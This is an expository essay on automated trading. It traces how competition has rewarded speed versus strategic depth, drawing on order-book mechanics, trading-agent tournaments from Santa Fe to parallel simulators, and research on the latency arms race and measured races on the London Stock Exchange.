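# Speed and strategic depth in the competition among trading algorithms

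## Automated markets and what competition in them selects

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and other assets, choosing prices and quantities and sending orders without a person approving each one. Firms have run such programs against one another for more than thirty years. Owners withdraw the programs that lose money and give more capital to those that earn it, so finance has one of the longest records of selection among machines. It is still unclear whether this selection has favoured programs that plan further ahead and adapt better or programs that are merely faster and simpler. Any answer has to start with the rules an electronic exchange uses to match buyers with sellers, because those rules determine what a program has to be good at.

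### The order book

Most electronic exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. More than half of the world's financial markets use one, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The best bid is the highest price in the book at which someone offers to buy, and the best offer is the lowest price at which someone offers to sell. The spread is the gap between the two.

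Kearns, Kulesza and Nevmyvaka (2010), in *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability*, work through a real snapshot of the order book for Microsoft shares. The best bid was $24.062 and the best offer $24.069, a spread of 0.7 cents. Suppose an order arrives to buy 2,000 shares at up to $24.08. The exchange matches it with the cheapest sell orders first, which are two orders of 500 shares at $24.069, one of 500 at $24.07 and one of 200 at $24.08. Each trade takes place at the price of the standing order. These orders supply 1,700 shares, and nobody else is selling at $24.08 or less. The remaining 300 shares join the book as a buy order at $24.08, which becomes the best bid, and the best offer is now $24.09.

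A moment later the company reports good results, and anyone who has read them would value the share at $24.30. The offer to sell at $24.09 is still in the book. It is now a stale quote, a posted offer that no longer reflects public information because its owner has not yet changed it. If someone's purchase order reaches the exchange before the owner's cancellation, the buyer gains 21 cents a share at the owner's expense. Traders call this latency arbitrage. Latency is the time between an event in the market and a trader's order reaching the exchange.

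Arrival time matters in calmer moments too. According to *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015), most exchanges apply price-time priority, under which the best price trades first and, among equal prices, the earliest order does. Exchanges also set a minimum price step, the tick. Once the spread has shrunk to one tick, nobody can improve on the best price without trading immediately, so traders can get ahead of rivals only by arriving sooner.

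A market maker is a trader who keeps standing offers to buy and to sell and earns the difference between their prices. In the Microsoft snapshot, buying 500 shares at the bid and selling them at the offer would bring in $3.50. Many exchanges also pay a rebate when a standing order trades. In the United States the rebate was usually a little under 0.3 cents a share when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, published its review, the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). The rebate is a large part of a market maker's income when the spread is this narrow.

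Gould and colleagues describe two risks for a market maker. It may end up holding shares it does not want, and it may be trading with people who know more than it does. A stale quote exposes it to the second risk for a fraction of a second. Competition among market makers still narrows the spread. *How much market making does a market need?* (Peržina and Swart, 2016) adds market makers to a simple mathematical model in which orders arrive at random, and calculates the exact rate of quoting at which the spread closes completely. The model has no cancellations and fixed supply and demand, so its quotes never go stale. In a real market, market makers need to be paid for that risk, which is one reason spreads stay open.

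### How trading became automated

As best Gorham (2011) could establish, the first fully electronic market was the New York Stock Exchange's bond system, launched in 1977. Derivatives exchanges followed in the 1980s and stock exchanges, with one exception, only at the very end of that decade. Before then, the big stock markets automated trading piece by piece. In 1984 New York introduced SuperDOT, which carried orders of up to 2,000 shares electronically to a specialist, the human market maker for a stock on the trading floor. Fifteen years later the system handled 90 percent of the exchange's volume, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, and within 18 months of the 1987 crash the whole floor had moved from paper order books to electronic ones. Specialists continued to quote the prices, however.

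Nasdaq dealers competed over screens, and a system for small orders executed trades automatically at their posted prices. Day traders soon learned to buy or sell through it before slow market makers had updated their quotes. These traders were known as "SOES bandits", after the system's initials, and the SEC Historical Society places them before 1990. People were therefore exploiting stale quotes manually well before programs took over.

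David Whitcomb, a finance professor at Rutgers University, founded Automated Trading Desk, one of the earliest high-frequency firms, in 1989. According to a Cato Institute review of the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of the industry, by the late 1990s an electronic venue called Island was executing trades in under 10 milliseconds and had become a leader in co-location, the placing of traders' computers next to the exchange's own. *High-Frequency Trading and the Material Political Economy of Finance* (MacKenzie, 2022) distinguishes the shift to electronic markets from the shift to automated ones, in which programs do the trading. Most face-to-face markets became electronic over about three decades, but many of them became automated only from about 2000.

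Two rule changes sped up the process. In 2001 American stock exchanges finished switching from prices in sixteenths of a dollar to prices in cents, which cut the smallest gap a market maker could count on between bid and offer from 6.25 cents to one. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, whose central provision, Rule 611, requires every trading venue to guard against executing an order at a worse price than the best one displayed at another venue, if the better quote is available immediately and automatically. Quotes that a person had to answer by hand lost their protection. The New York Stock Exchange opened its displayed quotes to fully automated trading in October 2006. Its average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009, by the SEC's figures, and over the same period its share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79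 percent to 25 percent.

The European Union achieved a similar result by different means. Its Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, in force from November 2007, stopped member states from requiring share trades to go through the national exchange. It left brokers to connect the competing venues and required them to seek the best result for their clients.

Rule 611 links exchanges by price only. An order that has waited longest at one exchange has no priority for a trade that goes to another exchange at the same price, so a market maker has to be early in many queues at once. The number of exchanges trading US stocks has grown from eight in 2005 to 17 now, according to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), which proposes to abolish the rule. Some of the commenters it cites blame the rule for narrowing competition among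 exchanges to matters such as speed and fees. Changes could come in early 2027, according to Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026). If the commenters are right, part of the value of speed in American markets came from regulation and could disappear with the rule.

### High-frequency and slower quantitative trading

Quantitative trading is trading in which a statistical model or a program picks the trades. High-frequency trading is quantitative trading with very low latency, many orders and short holding periods. The term has no precise legal definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes. The SEC instead listed the usual characteristics: very fast programs, co-located computers and direct data feeds, positions held very briefly, many orders cancelled soon after submission, and little or nothing held overnight.

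The holding period is the most important of these marks. Kearns and colleagues set it at between 10 milliseconds and 10 seconds for high-frequency trading, and considered even the upper figure generous. They reasoned that the profit on a trade arrives either almost at once, when only a fast trader can capture it, or over a longer period, when almost any competent electronic system can. In 2010 even slow electronic access took only some hundreds of milliseconds, a delay that makes very little difference to someone who plans to hold a share for a week.

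A trader who buys at the best offer and sells at the best bid pays roughly one full spread for the round trip, and prices seldom move far enough within a few milliseconds to cover it. Kearns and colleagues simulated a trader who knew the future and made only profitable trades of this kind. Across all US shares in 2008, when annual trading volume was about $50 trillion, that trader could have earned at most $21 billion with 10-second holding periods, and $21 million or less with the shortest. The calculation leaves out market makers, who collect the spread instead of paying it, so it does not set an upper limit on the whole industry's profits. It does show that even perfect prediction earns little at very short holding periods if the trader has to cross the spread both ways.

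These categories describe strategies. The SEC pointed out that a single firm may run many strategies at once, some that trade a great deal and others that do not.

### Speed, simplicity, strategic depth and adaptiveness

A trading program can be both fast and intelligent. The SEC named both qualities when it wrote that success in professional trading may depend on "the fastest systems and the most sophisticated trading strategies". Four properties need separate definitions.

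Speed means low latency. Simplicity means using few inputs and rules to get from market data to an order. Strategic depth is how far ahead a system plans, how much it models other traders, and how much computation goes into each decision. Adaptiveness is the ability to change behaviour when the market changes, whether the program changes itself or the people and machines behind it change it.

A trading program's speed does not determine how complex its strategy is. A program that cancels its offers to sell whenever a related futures price jumps is fast and simple, while one that buys the fifty shares that rose most over the past year, once a month, is slow and simple. Automated Trading Desk's programs were fast but less simple, because they predicted share prices, the subject of *A Material Political Economy* (MacKenzie, 2016). The firm was not unusual. Drawing on interviews with 194 market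 participants, MacKenzie's *Material Signals* identifies several classes of data pattern that shape how high-frequency algorithms buy, sell and interact with each other.

Depth and adaptiveness can also occur separately. A program that has to buy a million shares in a day might follow a timetable computed that morning to disturb the price as little as possible. Its plan extends hours ahead, but if the timetable is fixed, the program will keep following it when the market turns. A market-making program that widens its spread after every losing minute adapts but has no plan.

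Depth can refer to computation or to strategy. A large predictive model may perform billions of operations to forecast a price an hour ahead without modeling any rival or planning beyond the next order. A case that depends on such a model therefore supports only a limited claim about the rewards of deliberation.

The timing of the computation also matters. A firm can train an elaborate model overnight and reduce it to a table of numbers that its trading program looks up within a microsecond the next day. Someone who saw only the program would call it fast and simple, even though the firm did most of the computation before the market opened.

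### Three levels of selection

Competition in automated markets selects among trading programs, research processes and firms.

The trading program is the code that decides on and sends orders while the market is open. Managers switch off programs that lose money, give more capital to those that earn it, and copy the successful ones to other shares and exchanges. Rivals who work out what a program is doing also copy it. The speed of this selection depends on how long it takes to distinguish skill from luck. The usual measure of performance is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the riskless rate divided by the variability of returns, usually per year. If returns are independent from day to day, it takes about 4/S² years to tell a program with Sharpe ratio S from a worthless one with the usual statistical confidence. That is about four years at a ratio of 1 and ten trading days at a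 ratio of 10, which is more plausible for a program that places thousands of small bets a day than for one that places a few each month. Fast programs can therefore go through many rounds of selection before there is enough evidence to judge a slow one.

Firms produce and revise their trading programs through a research process that involves people, data, computers and model training. They guard their code closely, but their methods spread through published research and employees who change jobs, and other firms imitate them. Firms stop using a method when the programs it produces keep failing. Much of the adaptation in these markets may happen in the research process, since a program that never changes its own code may belong to a group that replaces it every week.

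A firm that compounds its profits faster than its rivals holds a growing share of the money in the market, and one that keeps losing closes, sells itself or moves elsewhere. By 2010, according to the SEC, the strategies of some proprietary trading firms (firms that trade with their own money) had largely replaced specialists and other traditional market makers on many venues. These firms had faster systems and were also helped by Regulation NMS, which had withdrawn protection from quotes that people handled by hand, so the specialists' decline is weak evidence about skill.

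Success at one level, such as the firm, need not mean success at another, such as the individual program. A firm with twenty programs can switch off fifteen and still grow. Its fast connections and its place in the exchange's data centre help both good and bad programs.

The cases can be read in three ways. Speed may have won, with quick, simple programs driving out elaborate ones and the money going to whoever had the lowest latency. In that case, firms with heavy research and middling network connections should have lost ground. Or depth may have won, with every serious competitor needing speed but none profiting from it for long. Then the largest gains should have gone to firms with better forecasts or longer plans, including firms that were never the quickest. Or each may have won at a different level, with programs staying fast and simple while the research behind them grew more elaborate.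 This last reading is the easiest to believe, but also the easiest to abuse, because almost any history can be made to fit it. It would still be wrong if firms with thin research and the best network connections kept taking business from heavy researchers, or if the programs themselves had come to do more of their planning while the market was open.

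## Contests between trading programs, from Santa Fe in 1990 to parallel simulators

Trading firms keep their programs secret, so researchers who want to compare programs publicly have to run their own contests. A very simple program won the first big contest, in 1990. More elaborate programs that learn from the market then took the lead. In a 2020 experiment, however, the market kept moving while the programs computed, and several of these programs fell behind.

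### The Santa Fe tournament

In March 1990 the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, began a series of trading tournaments for computer programs. Researchers from several fields and people in industry wrote the thirty programs that competed in 1990 and 1991. The institute's documentation for the contest, *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), offered $10,000 in prize money, which entrants would share in proportion to their programs' trading profits.

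The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post prices, as in an exchange's order book. Each program played a buyer or a seller and received tokens to trade, each with a private value. A buyer's profit on a token was its value minus the price paid, and a seller's was the price received minus the value.

*The Santa Fe Institute Competition Environment* describes a market in which time advanced in steps. In a bidding step, all traders could post bids and offers simultaneously, and a central monitor then announced them. In the trading step that followed, only the traders with the highest bid and the lowest offer could act, and either could accept the other's price. The steps alternated until the period ended. Private values stayed the same for a round of several periods and could then change. Computing a move quickly gave a program no advantage, because nobody could act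 between steps.

Todd Kaplan's entry won. As later researchers implemented his rule, a buyer that follows it works like this:

1. Post nothing, and watch the best bid and the best offer.
2. If the best offer is below the lowest price at which anything traded in the previous period, buy.
3. If the spread has shrunk to less than a set fraction of the best offer, buy.
4. If the period is nearly over, bid anyway.

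The buyer never pays more than its private value. A seller never accepts less than its private value, and it acts when the best bid is above the previous period's highest price. The private values seldom change, so the previous period's prices are a good guide, and the program doesn't have to calculate a forecast.

*Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994), the organisers' analysis of the 30 programs, reported that a simple rule of thumb was "significantly outperforming" programs that predicted prices statistically, optimised explicitly or used learning algorithms. The runner-up was very similar to Kaplan's program. Both would let the others negotiate and then, in the organisers' words, "jump in and steal the deal".

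Simplicity alone was not enough to win the tournament. Most of the entries were simple rules of thumb, and Chen and Tai point out in *A Comparison of Effective Trading Agents in Double Auction Markets* that some with the same general features as Kaplan's did badly. The market also did not need clever traders to work. Miller, Palmer and Rust found that prices typically converged to the competitive equilibrium, the price at which supply equals demand, and that the programs together realised nearly all the possible gains from trade.

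That convergence helps to explain why forecasting was so unprofitable. Rust (1997), in *Dealing with the Complexity of Economic Calculations*, argued that once prices settle quickly, a trader can learn almost everything it needs to know from a recent price. Studying rivals was also unprofitable, because a single session produced too much noise and too little data for a trader to identify an opponent's strategy. Rust allowed for an exception where the same traders meet repeatedly in the same market. Professional trading firms do this for years, so the tournament is weaker evidence against modelling rivals than against elaborate price forecasts.

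### What happens when everyone waits

Kaplan's program needed other programs to post prices. To see what would happen as it spread, the organisers ran evolutionary versions of the tournament, in which the more profitable programs became more numerous. According to Rust, irrational traders quickly died out. Kaplan's rule did best while the different types were about equally common. Niu and Parsons (2009) recount in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* that once its users were in the majority, trading became inefficient and the population went through a cycle of ups and downs. Those users were waiting for somebody else to narrow the spread, and too few other traders were left to do it.

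The same problem arose without any evolution in a later contest, the Trading Agent Competition. Its programs acted as travel agents and assembled trips for clients by bidding in many auctions at once. *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (2011), a paper on one of the entrants, calls the Santa Fe winner a "parasite strategy" because it relied on others to find a stable price. In the 2000 competition, most designers discovered that it was best to hold back all serious bidding until the end. Last-minute bids turned an open auction into what was practically a sealed one, and earlier prices no longer provided much information.

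Kaplan's program therefore succeeded by being simple and patient, in a contest where speed could give no advantage. Its success also depended on the mix of competing programs, and selection changed that mix.

### Programs that learn what price to quote

Most of the later contests used a laboratory method from the economist Vernon Smith. The experimenter gives each trader orders to buy or sell, each with a secret limit price, which is the most a buyer may pay or the least a seller may accept. The trader's profit is the gap between the limit price and the trade price. Together, the limit prices determine supply, demand and the equilibrium price.

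The simplest of the well-known programs is ZIC, for "zero intelligence constrained", which Gode and Sunder published in 1993. It quotes random prices, except that it may not trade at a loss. In five test markets, groups of ZIC traders realised 97.1 to 99.9 percent of the possible gains from trade, while people realised 90.2 to 100 percent. Random traders that were allowed to make losses did much worse, realising 48.8 to 90 percent. Most of the efficiency evidently came from the market's rules and the ban on losses, so an efficient market is poor evidence that its traders are intelligent.

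ZIP, which Dave Cliff developed at Hewlett-Packard in 1997, adjusts its profit margin a little after each event. A ZIP seller raises its margin when buyers accept prices above its own, and lowers it when a rival's cheaper offer finds no buyer. GD, from Gjerstad and Dickhaut, uses recent bids, offers and trades to estimate the chance that someone will accept each possible price, then quotes the price with the highest expected profit. IBM researchers extended it into GDX in 2002 by adding dynamic programming, a technique for planning a sequence of decisions, so GDX has the most strategic depth of these programs. AA, or "adaptive-aggressive", came from Vytelingum's doctoral thesis of 2006. It learns to change how aggressively it bids in response to short-term fluctuations, and adapts more slowly to broader trends in supply and demand.

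In 2001 an IBM team had people trade in the same market as modified versions of GD and ZIP. The programs made about 20 percent more profit than the people, and the result received press coverage around the world. The researchers suspected that human errors explained much of the gap, and the human traders improved as they got used to the software. De Luca and Cliff (2011) repeated the contest on a network of cheap netbooks and added the first tests of GDX against people. Later experiments found that AA beat people too.

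Cliff and Rollins (2020), in *Methods Matter*, suggest that this series of papers arguably sparked the growth of algorithmic trading. That gives the papers a lot of credit, since Automated Trading Desk had already been founded in 1989. The contests do show that a fairly simple program could beat a person at getting a good price for an order.

In contests among programs, those that learned now did better. Niu and Parsons describe tests by Tesauro and Das in which GD and ZIP beat both ZIC and Kaplan's rule, whether one trader of one type entered a market made up of another or the two types split the market evenly. By 2008 researchers commonly accepted the ranking AA, GDX, ZIP, ZIC, from best to worst. This ranking also runs from newest to oldest and, roughly, from most to least complex.

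Chen and Tai reused the Santa Fe trading rules, with four buyers and four sellers, and kept time in discrete steps so that fast calculation would give no advantage. GD earned the most on average, ahead of Kaplan's rule. Programs that adapted generally earned more than fixed rules of thumb, but their profits varied more.

They then added a trader that used genetic programming, a technique that breeds new rules by recombining and mutating the more successful old ones. The trader held a population of trading rules, picked one at random each morning and recorded how well that rule did. It eventually overtook GD with a population of 50 rules. It also did so with only five, although the rules that survived in that case were about as simple as they could be. The trader gained its advantage by constantly replacing its rules.

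This is a small example of an adaptive research process producing simple programs. The process was slow, as the trader needed from several hundred to more than 1,000 trading days (about four years) to do well. Larger populations learned faster. In populations of 50, the rules grew more complex when the opponents were stronger. This suggests that complexity sometimes helped, although Chen and Tai could not rule out that the breeding process just accumulates unnecessary code. The opponents could update their estimates but not redesign themselves, so the experiment does not show what happens when every competitor has a research process.

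### No program wins against every mix

The accepted ranking came from a few kinds of contest, usually an even split between two programs or one newcomer among many. The winner may change if the proportions are different.

Walsh and colleagues calculated how a population of ZIP, GD and Kaplan traders would evolve if the more profitable types became more common. They found four mixes at which the population would stop changing, two of them stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. When they modelled a slight improvement in GD by crediting it with a small part of the other programs' profits, GD took over from most starting mixes.

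A related search by Phelps and colleagues, also described in Niu and Parsons's survey, bred a program that learned only from its own profit in the previous round. This program formed an equilibrium with truth-telling, a rule that always quotes its own limit price. Of the possible mixes of these two programs with GD, then commonly regarded as the strongest competitor, and one other learner, 97 percent moved toward that equilibrium.

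AA's ranking also depended on the mix of traders. In a 2015 master's thesis, Vach found that AA beat GDX and ZIP when the programs were mixed in some proportions, and that GDX won in others. Cliff followed up in 2019 with more than 3.4 million simulated sessions and found mixes in which AA was outperformed by ZIP, and even by a rule that only improves the best price by one tick. He reported these results in *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, where he also noted that the earlier studies had used Smith's original method, which models a trading pit from before electronic markets.

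### Letting the market run while programs think

Vach had used a simulator in which separate computers traded over a network. Most of the others had used simulators that stop the market while a program computes. Hanifan and Cartlidge (2020) observe in *Fools Rush In* that research on trading agents had largely ignored computing speed and concentrated on how to set prices.

The Bristol Stock Exchange (BSE) is a public simulator that pauses while traders compute. It picks a trader at random, requests an order from it, processes the order and then lets every trader update its calculations. The simulated clock advances by the same amount each time. Rollins and Cliff (2020) explain in *Which Trading Agent is Best?* that a program that needs a millisecond to respond and one that needs ten seconds take equally long by that clock, and nothing in the market changes while either is working.

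Rollins built a parallel version, TBSE, in which each trader runs in its own thread, a sequence of computation that runs alongside the others. The exchange puts incoming orders in a queue and processes them as they arrived. The processor switches rapidly among the threads and gives each roughly equal time, so a program that needs little computation can finish one order and start on a second while a program that needs more is still working on its first. By then the price the slower program was responding to may no longer be available.

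Cliff and Rollins compared six programs: AA, GDX, ZIP, ZIC and two very simple ones, SHVR and GVWY, which each take fewer than ten lines of code. SHVR, or "Shaver", is a joking imitation of a high-frequency trader. It improves on the best price on its own side of the book by one tick if its limit allows, and otherwise does nothing. GVWY, or "Giveaway", always quotes its own limit price, so it is a truth-telling strategy.

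Every market had 20 buyers and 20 sellers. For each of the 15 pairs of programs, Cliff and Rollins tried 19 proportions, with the first program running from 1 to 19 of the 20 traders on each side, and ran 1,000 sessions for each proportion. They did this in both simulators, with a static equilibrium price and with one that rose and fell in a wave, for a total of 1,140,000 sessions. The program with the higher average profit per trader won the session. The table shows the percentage of sessions that the first program in each pair won.

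| Pair | Pausing, static price | Parallel, static price | Pausing, moving price | Parallel, moving price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA against ZIC | 73 | 89 | 74 | 86 |
| AA against ZIP | 71 | 65 | 80 | 49 |
| AA against GDX | 60 | 51 | 81 | 46 |
| GDX against ZIC | 72 | 56 | 58 | 46 |
| GDX against ZIP | 83 | 45 | 68 | 26 |
| ZIP against ZIC | 52 | 66 | 46 | 90 |
| SHVR against ZIC | 69 | 78 | 71 | 75 |
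| SHVR against ZIP | 78 | 72 | 84 | 46 |
| SHVR against AA | 46 | 44 | 46 | 38 |
| SHVR against GDX | 60 | 21 | 80 | 14 |
| GVWY against ZIC | 53 | 75 | 55 | 68 |
| GVWY against ZIP | 57 | 68 | 62 | 52 |
| GVWY against AA | 39 | 35 | 38 | 46 |
| GVWY against GDX | 35 | 59 | 58 | 71 |
| GVWY against SHVR | 40 | 41 | 40 | 44 |

The pausing simulator with a static price, which is closest to the older studies, reproduces the accepted ranking of AA, GDX, ZIP and ZIC. Running the traders in parallel reverses three results with a static price and seven with a moving one. The change is particularly large for GDX against ZIP. With moving prices, GDX wins by 12,986 sessions to 6,014 in the pausing simulator but loses by 5,007 to 13,993 in the parallel one.

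GVWY can profit even though it quotes its own limit price, because a trade takes place at the price of the standing order, as in the Microsoft example. If a GVWY buyer has a limit of $1.20 and the best offer is $1.05, it bids $1.20, buys at $1.05 and makes 15 cents. If the best offer is $1.25, its bid joins the book at $1.20, and a later trade at that price earns it nothing. GVWY therefore makes all its money from prices that other traders have already posted. It takes every profitable offer it can reach, whereas ZIC's random bids often fall short of a good one.

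The paper's subtitle, *A Trading Agent with No Intelligence Routinely Outperforms AI-Based Traders*, is true of GVWY against GDX but only just true against ZIP, which loses 52 percent of the sessions with parallel trading and moving prices. AA beats GVWY in all four settings, by 10,227 sessions to 8,773 in the most realistic one. SHVR also beats GVWY in all four.

No program beats all the others in that setting. AA beats GVWY, GVWY beats ZIP and ZIP beats AA, all by narrow margins. With 19,000 sessions for each pair, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but win counts do not measure how much money changed hands. A program that usually wins by a penny and occasionally loses by a dollar could lead in this table while losing money overall.

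### How much of the change is computing time

Rollins and Cliff attribute the fall of GDX to its long computing time, which lets simpler, faster programs act first. The static-price results against ZIP and GVWY fit that explanation well. GDX chooses prices by the same rule throughout, but it beats both programs when the market pauses while it computes and loses to both when trading continues.

Moving prices account for part of GDX's decline. GDX learns from recent trades, which predict the next trade less well when the equilibrium keeps shifting. In the pausing simulator, where slow computation carries no penalty, its share of wins against GVWY falls from 65 percent to 42 percent once prices move. Against ZIP, parallel trading has the larger effect. It alone lowers GDX's share of wins by about 37 percentage points, moving prices alone by about 14, and the two together by 56.

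Other results are hard to explain by computing time. SHVR does almost no calculation, so it should do better against GDX when the market doesn't pause for GDX to compute, but it does much worse. With moving prices, SHVR beats GDX in 80 percent of sessions when the market pauses and in only 14 percent when it does not, losing by 2,625 sessions to 16,375. GDX also does better against AA when the market does not pause. ZIP computes more than ZIC, whose rule fits on a single line, yet ZIP narrowly loses to ZIC when the market pauses and wins 90 percent of their sessions in the parallel simulator.

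The parallel simulator changes how much computing time matters, and it also lets a program that needs little computation send orders more often. This may hurt SHVR. Several SHVR buyers that respond quickly to one another will raise the best bid tick by tick until they approach their own limits, and a GDX seller can take the resulting high price. If this happens, SHVR's speed is the reason it loses. A direct test would artificially slow one program without changing its pricing rule.

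The mix of traders also matters. In Rollins and Cliff's first set of parallel experiments, AA could still beat ZIP when few traders used AA, but lost once more than half did. Between GDX and ZIC, whichever was in the minority won. Computing time does not change with the mix, so it cannot explain these differences by itself. Rollins and Cliff doubt that any program could dominate in a sufficiently realistic market.

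A trading firm's computing times would differ from those in these experiments, where all the programs are written in Python and share a processor equally. A firm could rewrite GDX in a faster language, run it on better hardware or work out much of its answer before trading starts. Any of these changes might restore GDX's position without making its strategy simpler, because the simulator penalises computation at the moment of trading.

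The older ranking itself resulted from selection in the research process. Cliff and Rollins trace how each new paper adopted the test methods of the one before, back to Smith's paper of 1962. For years researchers compared programs in simulators that did not penalise computation. These contests gave designers no reason to limit it, and the programs judged best became more elaborate. The tests were probably not the only cause, since academic journals also reward new methods.

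All of these programs had an easier job than a market maker. They received orders with limit prices that ruled out a loss, and they never had to decide whether to hold a position overnight. In the 2020 experiments the equilibrium price moved in a smooth wave, with no sudden news that would let one trader profit from another's stale quote. A GVWY trader can safely quote its limit because the experimenter has given it the asset's value, which a real trader has to estimate.

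## The race to react first on stock exchanges

Unlike in the simulated contests, news reaches a real exchange without warning. All standing offers at the old price become bargains for other traders at once, and the first to reach the exchange takes them. No other part of automated trading rewards speed so directly, and the reward remains even when everyone becomes faster.

### From a price jump to a stale quote

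Take a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades on an exchange near New York. A futures contract on the same index trades in Chicago. Suppose a share in the fund is worth $500.00, and a market maker offers to buy at $499.99 and sell at $500.01. The futures price then jumps, and every professional trader can work out that a share in the fund is now worth $500.05.

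The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer to sell. Other firms send orders to buy at $500.01, usually marked "immediate or cancel", which means the exchange must execute them at once or discard them. The exchange's matching engine, the computer that pairs orders, handles these messages one at a time in order of arrival. If a buy order arrives first, its sender gains 4 cents a share and the market maker loses the same amount. If the cancellation arrives first, the offer is gone and the buy orders are discarded. Traders call this kind of latency arbitrage "sniping".

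All the firms in this example know the new value, and none has private information or a better forecast. The profit exists only because the exchange has to put their messages in some order. Even if they all received the news at the same instant and had identical equipment, one firm's message would come first.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, list many other pairs of prices that set off the same race, such as those of options and their underlying shares, government bonds of slightly different maturities, and the same commodity for delivery on different dates. The simplest case is a single American share, which trades on more than a dozen exchanges. A price change on one can make the quotes on all the others stale.

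### Why getting faster does not end the race

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) models this contest with one asset, whose value everyone can observe and which jumps at random times. Investors also arrive at random, and each wants to buy or sell one share immediately. Several equally fast firms can post quotes or wait to snipe the quotes of others, and can switch freely between the two.

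A firm that quotes a spread of *s* around the true value earns *s*/2 from each investor. When the value jumps by more than *s*/2, it may lose the difference to a sniper. Competition settles the spread at the level where

investor arrivals per minute × *s*/2 = price jumps per minute × expected gain from hitting a stale quote.

The number of firms does not affect this condition. With *N* equally fast firms, the one that quotes has one chance in *N* of cancelling in time, so on average it bears (*N* − 1)/*N* of the possible loss. It also gives up the one chance in *N* it would have had of sniping another firm's quote. Its income from investors has to cover both amounts, which together equal the full possible loss.

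Suppose 20 investors arrive each minute, and the stock's value jumps by 5 cents twice a minute. If *h* is the half-spread in cents, then 20*h* = 2(5 − *h*), which makes *h* about 0.45 cents. Each jump offers a gain of about 4.55 cents, so the prize is about 9.1 cents a minute for each share quoted. Investors pay all of this through the spread, since 20 half-spreads also come to about 9.1 cents.

With five firms, each earns about 1.8 cents a minute. One firm posts quotes, collects 9.1 cents a minute from investors, and loses four fifths of that to the other four firms, the snipers. Each sniper wins a fifth of the races.

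The calculation does not include latency. If all five firms react within a millisecond and one buys equipment that halves its reaction time, that firm wins every race and its income rises from 1.8 to 9.1 cents. The other four have to buy the same equipment or give up. Once they buy it, each firm again earns 1.8 cents, less the cost of the upgrade, and the next improvement is worth as much as the last. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) classes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off.

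New firms will join the race as long as their share of the prize covers the cost of being fast. If the equipment costs 1 cent a minute, nine firms can compete, and together they spend nearly all of the 9.1 cents. Budish and colleagues concluded that the exchange's rules were at fault, and proposed that exchanges match orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second.

They also looked for the pattern in real prices and found that competition had not reduced the size or frequency of arbitrage opportunities, but had only raised the speed a firm needed to capture them. They estimated that arbitrage between S&P 500 futures and the fund that tracks the same index was worth about $75 million a year.

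Every firm in the model already knows the asset's value, so the model cannot be used to determine whether forecasting is profitable. It describes trading on signals so plain that no firm can gain by interpreting them better. Measurement is needed to establish how much of real trading fits that description.

### Cables, towers and a microsecond to think

In the example, news of the futures price has to travel about 1,200 kilometres from Chicago. In 2010 a private company completed a $300 million cable between Chicago and the New York area, as Romero (2015) recounts in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*. Microwave towers soon provided a faster link, and lasers followed. Light takes about 6 milliseconds to cover the distance through glass fibre but about 4 through air, so even a straight cable would be slower than a chain of towers.

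Firms have since spent money on undersea cables, land next to exchanges and space on the exchanges' roofs. In 2021 there were reports of dedicated satellite links between North America, Europe and Asia. Inside the data centre, exchanges make the cords to their customers' computers the same length so that no customer gains from sitting closer.

When several firms' signals arrive at nearly the same time, the race depends on how quickly each firm's machine reacts. Many firms have moved their fastest programs from software to programmable chips. A firm can configure such a chip for a single task, so that it receives a price message and sends an order without using an operating system.

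A trading program that has about a microsecond to react can do little computation. An ordinary 3-gigahertz processor completes about 3,000 clock cycles in that time. A single read from its main memory can take about 300 cycles, so ten successive reads can use up the whole microsecond. A programmable chip can do many calculations in parallel, but it also has no time for a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. The reacting program therefore has to be short. It can compare a few incoming prices with thresholds that slower computers calculated beforehand.

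Designers can also make an algorithm faster without changing its strategy. *C++ Design Patterns for Low-latency Applications Including High-frequency Trading* (2023) reports that low-latency programming techniques made one trading algorithm about 87 percent faster. It also describes research on a stock traded in Germany, in which a 1 percent increase in latency was associated with a 0.9 percent increase in the likelihood of an unwanted change in the order book.

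### Counting the races in London

Ordinary market data do not reveal races because they omit failed attempts to trade. If an order to buy arrives after the offer has gone, the order book does not change and the public feed does not record the attempt. The exchange's own message records include these attempts. Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, used its legal powers to obtain such records from the London Stock Exchange. They contain about 2.2 billion messages, covering the shares of 350 large companies on 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015.

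Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book. At least one had to be trying to trade, at least one had to succeed, and at least one had to fail. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed at least another 29 to respond. The window for a race was therefore usually a little under 200 microseconds, and Aquilina and colleagues capped it at 500.

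The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If the same number of messages had arrived at random, two would have arrived within 200 microseconds of each other on the same side of the book only once or twice a day. The races in such a share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22 percent of its trading volume.

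The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. A firm that took 46 microseconds longer to make a better calculation would have lost roughly half of the races it was winning. In about 4 percent of races, the later message won because it went through a different entry point and got through faster.

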